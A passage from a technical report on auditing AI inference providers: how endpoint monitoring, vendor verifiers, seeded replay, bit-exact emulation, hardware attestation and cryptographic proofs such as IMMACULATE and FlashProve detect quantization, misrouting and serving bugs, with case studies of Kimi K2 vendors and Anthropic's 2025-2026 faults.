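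Not all 37 changes affected the model's answers. On one endpoint run by Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens. Two other changes appeared on both the free and paid endpoints for the same model, so the total probably counts them twice.

B3IT found eight lasting changes in a much shorter period, and a public record explains one of them. On 29 January 2026, Together redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B, according to the company's changelog as reported by Chauvin and colleagues. A program that still used the old name could have received answers from the new model. Together had also redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January. B3IT detected changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic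 and Atlas Cloud, and the team suspects that both companies made a similar switch, but no record confirms it.

The team had contacted some providers about earlier changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The two monitoring projects reported 45 changes but could directly corroborate only one from a public record.

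### Kimi K2 and its vendors

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* is a public test that compares other companies' endpoints for Kimi K2, Moonshot's open-weight model, with Moonshot's own. Many customers use K2 as an agent that calls tools such as a web search. To call a tool, the model writes a request in JSON, a structured text format that software can check automatically, so serving faults are easier to spot in these requests than in ordinary prose.

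Schema accuracy, one of the test's measures, is the share of tool calls that follow the required format. The other main measure, trigger similarity, compares decisions about whether to call a tool at all. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, the documentation for an adapted version of the test, defines it as an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (prompts on which both endpoints call a tool) / (total calls by both endpoints).

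If Moonshot's endpoint calls a tool on 1,000 prompts, a vendor's endpoint calls one on 900, and 800 prompts are in both groups, the similarity is (2 × 800) / (1,000 + 900), or 84%.

Karvonen and colleagues cite scores of 61 to 72% for some Kimi K2 vendors as evidence of dramatic differences in quality. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a correct service would score. In the 15 November 2025 results for a later version, Kimi K2 Thinking, all endpoints sampled at a temperature of 1, so the same model could make different decisions about the same prompt. Moonshot's own Turbo endpoint is listed in those results with a similarity of "≥73%". A vendor could therefore score well below 100% while serving the model correctly.

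The bottom of the scale is also well above zero. Moonshot's main endpoint made 1,958 tool calls. If those calls came from the full set of 4,000 prompts, a vendor that made the same number of calls on randomly chosen prompts would score about 49%, which leaves a meaningful range of perhaps 25 points. The 61 to 72% scores came from an earlier version of the model, so they can't be placed exactly on this scale, but they could reflect serious faults in some services and mostly sampling noise in others.

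The two measures can also give conflicting results. In the November results, every tool call from Fireworks had the correct format, but Fireworks made only 1,703 calls, 13% fewer than Moonshot's main endpoint, a difference that a test of the format alone would have missed.

Some failures come from the serving software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer debugged Kimi K2 on vLLM to try to match Moonshot's endpoints, which had made thousands of tool calls without a format error. The fixes included updates to the published files for each version of the model, so a vendor that ran the original files on standard software could have scored badly without quantizing anything.

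Hardware changes can also affect what an audit finds. Leshin and colleagues monitored Kimi K2 with Stability Monitor in November 2025 and found differences between providers. One provider, Parasail, confirmed that it had replaced hardware. Replacing hardware is a normal part of running a service, though customers may reasonably want to know about it.

Moonshot AI has since broadened the test. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes checks that include image questions, to test how a vendor prepares images for the model, and competition mathematics with long answers. The mathematics is meant to reveal KV cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. Moonshot also gives infrastructure companies access to new models before release so that they can test their systems, and it plans a public leaderboard. Moonshot competes with the vendors it grades, so it helps that others can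 run most of the test themselves.

### Faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published unusually detailed explanations of its failures, which let readers consider which tests would have detected them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Models and dates | Effect |
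|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September and complete by 18 September | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A configuration error corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| The sampler's top-k step failed | Haiku 3.5, from 25 or 26 August to 4 September; possibly Opus 3 until 12 September, and Sonnet 4 | the most probable token sometimes disappeared |

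Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's own tests detected them. Complaints began in early August, but at first they looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company did not investigate until late that month. Its benchmarks had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September.

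The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When 0.8% of requests were misrouted, an auditor would have needed a random sample of about 370 requests for a 95% chance of including one that was misrouted. In the worst hour, 18 would have been enough. The requests would have to come from separate conversations, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. Anthropic hasn't published how much the misrouted answers differed from normal ones, so it is unknown how many tokens an auditor would need to recognise them.

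An outside monitor would probably have missed this fault. At the initial misrouting rate, 15 B3IT requests had an 89% chance of all reaching the correct servers. Misrouting 16% of traffic would have raised B3IT's average distance by at most 0.16, even if every misrouted request had returned a different token. That probably would not have kept the average above the 0.5 threshold for four days.

The top-k fault surfaced when Anthropic tried to fix a precision problem. Anthropic computed token probabilities in BF16 on Google's TPU chips, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, converted some operations to FP32. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic added a workaround for temperature 0 in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the sampler and removed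 the workaround, which exposed a separate bug in a fast, approximate version of top-k. With some batch sizes and model configurations, this version returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Token-DiFR would suit this kind of fault, since Anthropic has the weights and could replay its own traffic. If the sampler drops a token that the reference scores far above the others, the margin is large. In simulations by Karvonen and colleagues, a rare sampler bug could take 10,000 tokens to detect, but the real bug may have been more or less frequent. The reference would also need a sampler without the same bug. Anthropic's code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a reference that ran its top-k step on them could have exposed the error. Activation fingerprints would not have helped, because they don't test the sampler.

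The corrupted output should have been easier to detect, because a reference model would give a Thai character in the middle of an English answer a tiny probability. A verifier could flag it even using cross-entropy without a seed, if it checked individual tokens instead of only the average. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also switched to exact top-k and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

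### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

In 2026, complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had a different kind of cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, says that the API and the systems that run the models were unaffected. The company traced the complaints to changes in the software that prepares requests for the models:

- On 4 March, Claude Code lowered its default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning could make the program appear frozen. A message in the product explained the change. Anthropic reversed it on 7 April after users objected.
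- On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It meant to do this once per session, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had made earlier decisions. The company fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, a new instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and generally 100 words in final answers. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

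A check of the weights would have found nothing wrong in any of these cases. Seeded replay and activation fingerprints would also have found nothing wrong if the verifier used the exact requests Claude Code had sent, because the model processed them correctly. An outside monitor that sent its own prompts to the API would have seen no change either. To find such faults, a verifier has to compare the complete request with what the product is supposed to send, or test the product as a whole.

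Testing the whole product is difficult. The reasoning bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so single-question tests could not trigger it. Anthropic did not catch it through code reviews, automated tests or use by its own staff. Unrelated internal experiments made the problem harder to reproduce, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause.

The word limits also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic detected their effect only when it ran a broader set of evaluations with individual lines of the instructions removed, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. If the drop was from 50% to 47% of tasks solved, a comparison would need about 4,350 independent tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same tasks on both versions would reduce that number, but a small benchmark could still easily miss the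 change.

### Attributing a difference

None of these audits confirmed a case of undisclosed quantization. This is only weak evidence that the practice doesn't occur, because auditors could rarely establish the cause of a change. When they did, they usually relied on evidence other than the test statistic, such as a changelog, a provider's reply or a close look at the prompt format.

An auditor can narrow down the possible causes by changing one part of the reference at a time. If an endpoint's score returns to normal when the reference uses an older chat template, the template alone can explain the difference. If the score stays high with the right template and sampler settings but the endpoint matches a reference with FP8 weights, quantization becomes more likely. But an FP8 KV cache can produce much the same score, so the auditor may still not know whether the provider quantized the weights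 or the cache.

Intent is harder to establish than the technical cause. During Anthropic's routing fault, a changing share of requests went to servers with a different configuration, and that share rose after the company changed how it balanced traffic. A provider that deliberately sent some customers to a cheaper model at busy times could produce a similar pattern, so an outside test of the answers could not have shown whether the misrouting was deliberate. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and its detailed account supports an accidental cause, but the evidence for that comes from its internal records.

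If an endpoint passes every check at temperature 0 but fails at higher temperatures, the provider might be deliberately evading detection by recognising the checks and sending them to the correct model. An innocent explanation is that the serving software has a special rule for temperature 0, as Anthropic's did with its workaround of December 2024. Chauvin and colleagues found that many endpoints behave differently at exactly 0 than just above it, and they suspect that such rules exist in the serving software.

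## Exact recomputation and cryptographic proofs: what stronger guarantees cost

The tests described so far all tolerate some difference between the provider and the reference, so they can miss a small fault. A verifier that could reproduce the provider's computation bit for bit would need no tolerance, and could use random spot checks instead of averages over thousands of tokens. Cryptographic proofs can extend this kind of guarantee to a verifier that doesn't have the weights. Both approaches require much more from the provider than a shared seed does.

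### Reproducing a GPU's rounding

Cankaya found that repeated runs in vLLM and Transformers gave bit-for-bit identical results when the GPU type, software and settings were the same, even on different physical cards and without batch-invariant kernels. The exceptions came from some kernels for integer-quantized weights, in which parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. For this reason, runs of Kimi K2 Thinking could not be reproduced exactly.

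With other kernels, a verifier can repeat the computation if the provider records five things:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the format the provider deployed
- how the provider split the model across GPUs, for prefill and for decoding
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each pass through the model

The first four rarely change, and the fifth is one whole number per pass. If a server mixes prefill and decoding in the same pass, it also has to record each request's stage and length. The verifier doesn't need other customers' text, because the content of neighbouring requests never affected the result in Cankaya's tests.

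The simplest way to use these records is to rerun the request on the same type of GPU. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and copies the rounding of NVIDIA's chips. A GPU's matrix unit adds several products to a running total at once. It lines them up with the largest number and cuts off digits too far to the right. Suppose the running total is 100, the products are 0.6 and 0.6, and the unit keeps only whole numbers. It cuts both products to 0 and returns 100, whereas adding the products first would give 101. The emulator follows the same rule with binary digits, using a 26-bit window for the A100. It also looks up the chip's approximations for operations such as exponentials and uses a catalogue of the kernels NVIDIA's library uses for each matrix shape, because the kernel determines the order of addition.

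Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B. It reproduced every value in one of the model's feed-forward blocks on A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs, and all 71 million values from an attention block at 4,000 tokens. Its run through all 36 layers matched an A100's exactly at 32 and 250 tokens. The remaining mismatch was on the H100 with a 100-token input, where NVIDIA's library used a proprietary kernel and 37.9% of the values in one step differed. The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or chips from other companies.

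The provider can store a hash of the final layer's vector at the last token of a long sequence instead of storing all these values. That vector depends on every earlier layer and, through attention, on every earlier token, so a rounding difference anywhere will almost always change some of its bits. A random projection, as in an activation fingerprint, would also work. Neither covers the sampler, which the verifier has to check separately.

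Emulation is slow, but random sampling limits how much of it a verifier needs. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens a day would occupy about three server processors without the overhead of emulation, and at least ten times as many with it. A heavier workload of 32,000 sequences of 100,000 tokens would occupy 275 processors without the overhead. The same multiplier implies thousands in total, although the paper's main text gives a range of tens to hundreds.

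### What a bit-exact match adds

Quantization can often be detected without this much precision. When Cankaya replayed runs on a different generation of GPU without emulating the original, the difference between two 4-bit formats was 21 to 27 times as large as the hardware noise. The effect of changing the batch size was no larger than the noise. Such small effects matter for Cankaya's main concern, verifying agreements between rival states, because an unreported request in a batch could itself be a violation.

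Exact recomputation can also catch a provider that generates an answer with a 4-bit model and then runs the finished text through the correct model in a single pass to produce the hash. Prefill and decoding round differently, so the hash would usually be wrong. Activation fingerprints miss this trick because they tolerate the rounding difference.

A mismatch shows that something in the record is wrong but doesn't identify the error. Moving between two versions of NVIDIA's software, CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, changed a model's internal vectors by 1 to 5%, so an honest provider that logged the wrong version would fail the check. A match doesn't rule out software faults or quantization, because a verifier that runs the provider's faulty software will reproduce its faults, and a provider that declares a 4-bit model will pass by running one.

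### Auditing a model with secret weights

Exact recomputation requires the weights, which a closed-model developer won't share. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, describe an audit in which the provider does the recomputation and proves the result:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision weights.
2. With each answer, it sends a hash of the logits it used, or of a shorter record of the top candidates. It keeps the record itself, which takes about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models.
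3. The auditor sends requests that look like a normal customer's and reveals its identity only after receiving the answers.
4. The provider runs each audited answer through the committed model in FP32 and proves how far the original probabilities were from the recomputed ones at each token.

The provider can't tell which answers it will have to prove, and the hashes prevent it from changing its records afterwards. The method doesn't need bit-exact results because it measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Guo and colleagues used total variation distance, the same measure that B3IT applies to token frequencies. The table shows how often this distance exceeded 0.1.

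| Model | BF16 | FP8 | Smaller model substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.074% | 5.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.0066% | 1.6% | not tested |

The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed a set distance. This caught 42 to 99% of answers from a substituted model but only 1.3 to 10.3% of FP8 answers, so the audit has to check many answers. Guo and colleagues propose checking 3,000 requests a day and rejecting a provider with four or more flags. They estimate that a provider using FP8 for a tenth of its traffic would have at least a 30% chance of failing on any one day. Its chance of passing every day for a month would then be about one in 40,000.

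The claimed false positive rate, below one in 100,000 answers, is less well supported. Guo and colleagues saw no false alarms, but they tested only thousands of requests and estimated the rate by fitting a curve to the most extreme honest results. Testing 3,000 honest answers without a false alarm would rule out only rates above about one in 1,000. At that rate, an honest provider would fail the daily audit about 35% of the time.

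Keeping the records reduced throughput by 0.3 to 1.0%. Proving an audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it, which is practical only because audits are rare. According to the abstract, the method works without trusted hardware, but the prototype produced its proofs inside Intel TDX, a protected area of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from tampering with a program. An auditor who doesn't trust Intel would need a cryptographic proof instead, which would take more computation.

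### Checking a calculation without repeating it

Cryptographic proofs work because a random combination of results will almost always expose an error. A simple example is Freivalds' check from 1977, which Lim and Yong (2026) mention in *Seal, Then Sample*. Suppose a provider claims to have multiplied matrices W and X to get Y. The verifier picks a random row of numbers r and compares rY with (rW)X.

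If W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and X has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), then Y has rows (5, 2) and (11, 4). With r = (2, 1), both sides of the comparison equal (21, 8). If the provider had claimed 12 instead of 11, the side computed from Y would equal (22, 8), and the check would fail. Multiplying two large n × n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications, while the check takes about 3n². If the verifier draws each entry of r at random from billions of possible values, a wrong answer has almost no chance of passing.

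In this form, the verifier needs W. A proof system replaces W with a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. Many systems first use a Reed–Solomon code to expand the weights into a longer list of values. For example, two weights define a line, and the provider could record eight points on it. Two different lines share at most one point, so changing either weight would change at least seven of the eight. The verifier can therefore detect a change by checking a few random points. The provider hashes the recorded values, then combines the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, until one remains, which is the commitment.

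Earlier systems applied such methods to much smaller models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a newer proof system, reports that zkGPT proves a run of GPT-2 in about 22 seconds and that zkLLM takes under fifteen minutes for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. With FlashProve, the provider commits to the model's weights once. For each request, it commits to the intermediate values and proves that they follow from the prompt and the committed weights. The proof is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing else about the weights.

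The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main costs:

- Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.
- The client downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once, plus an 18.78 MB proof for each 1,024-token request.
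- Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model in FP8 with vLLM, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

The proof takes up about 18 KB per token, while an activation fingerprint takes up a few bytes. One H100 proves about 110 tokens per second. Solberg reports that it works on 24 requests at a time, so each batch takes almost four minutes.

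FlashProve's default proof checks only one token, the most probable continuation of the text so far, according to Solberg, whose own system competes with it. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. Solberg also writes that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and that it accepts a reply the provider cut short as a complete one.

The team used Lean, a tool for checking mathematical proofs by computer, to verify the protocol's main guarantees. The verification doesn't cover the program that produces the protocol's proofs. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

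### Proving an integer version of the model

FlashProve's guarantee applies to an integer-only version of the model, because its proof needs arithmetic in which each calculation has one defined result. In tests on two sets of text, this version's preferred token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If the differences were independent, then even at the lower rate the two versions would give the same 100-token greedy answer less than once in 1,000 times. A provider that wants to prove its replies token by token therefore has to serve the integer version.

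The integer version of Maverick came from a third party's 4-bit release of the weights, so a valid proof certifies a quantized model rather than the original. The proof can still help someone check whether a published safety test applies to the service. If the proofs from an evaluator's test and the proofs customers later receive are tied to the same commitment, the evaluator and the customers used the same weights at the same precision.

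Solberg's own system, Sable, shows that exact proofs can reduce accuracy. It can prove a complete reply, including random sampling from a seed, and proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. But the integer version of the model that Sable uses agrees with the BF16 model's preferred token at only 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, is 8.3% above BF16's, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary FP8 version. A customer who insisted on an exact proof to avoid FP8 would therefore get a model with perplexity further from the original's. The practical loss may be small, since the integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of BF16 on two standard benchmarks. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights.

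### Proving random parts of a floating-point run

Proving only some of the computation takes fewer resources. Lim and Yong divided a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 163 parts, committed to the values passing between them, and proved the first, the last and three chosen at random. The proof took 1,259 seconds and occupied 4.34 MiB. A single false part among the other 161 would be caught less than 2% of the time, but using a different set of weights throughout would make nearly every part false. The random choice has to come from outside the provider. A provider that falsified half the parts would escape about one draw in eight, and if the draw depended only on its own commitments, it could keep trying until it escaped.

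*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher rather than Anthropic's team, extends this approach to ordinary floating-point serving. The server records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation while it runs normally, and commits to them afterwards. For each randomly chosen block, the proof shows that the output is within a rounding tolerance of the correct result for the recorded inputs. Since every check starts from recorded inputs, an honest server's rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. The design also hides the weights and any private instructions in the prompt.

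By default, the guarantee is only that less than half of the computation is outside the tolerance, so a provider could quantize 49% of it and stay within the limit. If half the computation in a group is outside the tolerance, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵, so a provider is very unlikely to escape detection even by retrying many times. Lowering the limit to 10% raises the number of samples across three groups from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by 6.6.

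The theorem doesn't show that quantization falls outside the tolerance. Song says that whether a money-saving shortcut produces bad blocks has to be measured for each model. The evidence that the method can tell two neighbouring number formats apart is therefore experimental, as it is for the statistical tests. In one measurement, quantizing all the matrix multiplications put 68% of the computation outside the tolerance when each block counted separately, and 100% under a stricter rule that also counts blocks depending on faulty ones. A milder format could produce lower figures. Encouragingly, the check rejected none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks from five models.

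The largest reductions in overhead are still hypothetical. Proving a reply from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 103 times as long as generating it, even in a mode that uses fewer samples and an outside source of randomness. FlashProve's multiple of 72 to 94 isn't directly comparable because, according to Song, it is measured against prefill, which is faster than generation. Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies to keep the total overhead manageable. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model proved only one component and revealed some of the weights.

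### Hardware attestation

Some processors can sign a statement about the software they are running, which is called remote attestation. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes it as proof that nobody has tampered with the code running on an AI chip. Attestation can establish the model's precision only if the signed statement covers the weights and settings as well as the program. Even then, an approved program with a bug, such as the top-k fault in Anthropic's servers, would pass. The verifier also has to trust the chip maker's signing keys, firmware and protection against attacks, even though the provider has physical control of the machine. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, NVIDIA's stated protections for the H100 exclude sophisticated physical attacks. Attestation adds far less overhead than a cryptographic proof. Song cites a throughput loss of 2.9%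 when an H100 serves 64 requests at once and 15.4% when it serves one, while Guo and colleagues put the overhead at about 20%.

### Comparing the guarantees

The figures in this table come from different models and tests, so they indicate the scale of each method's overhead but not a precise ranking.

| Method | What a pass supports | What the provider must do | Data | Extra computation | Sensitivity to quantization |
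|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | the text fits the reference's distribution | nothing | hundreds of answers | reference answers | 4-bit in most models, 8-bit in some |
| Token-DiFR | the tokens fit the reference and seed | share the seed and sampler details | a seed | one prefill pass by the verifier | 4-bit in about 1,000 tokens, FP8 KV cache in up to 10,000 |
| Activation-DiFR | the correct model processed the text | change its serving software | from under 1 to about 7 bytes per token in most tests | one prefill pass by the verifier | 4-bit in about 4 tokens, FP8 KV cache in about 16 |
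| Bit-exact emulation | the run matches the provider's record | record hardware, software and batch sizes | a hash and the record | at least 10 times the normal arithmetic for checked runs | any change that alters the hashed vector |
| IMMACULATE | the probabilities stay close to the committed model's | keep records and prove audited answers | about 1 KB stored per token | 0.3–1.0% of throughput; 400–900 times for audited answers | flags 1.3–10.3% of FP8 answers |
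| FlashProve | the checked token follows from the committed integer model | serve the integer model and prove its replies | 18.78 MB per request, plus 6.5 MB once | 72–94 times | exact, but only for the integer model |
| FlashProve-Next | less than half the computation is outside the tolerance | record each run and prove samples | 8 MiB per reply | about 103 times on a small model | measured separately for each model |
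| Hardware attestation | approved code ran on a genuine chip | use supported chips | a signed statement | roughly 3–20% | only if the statement covers weights and precision |
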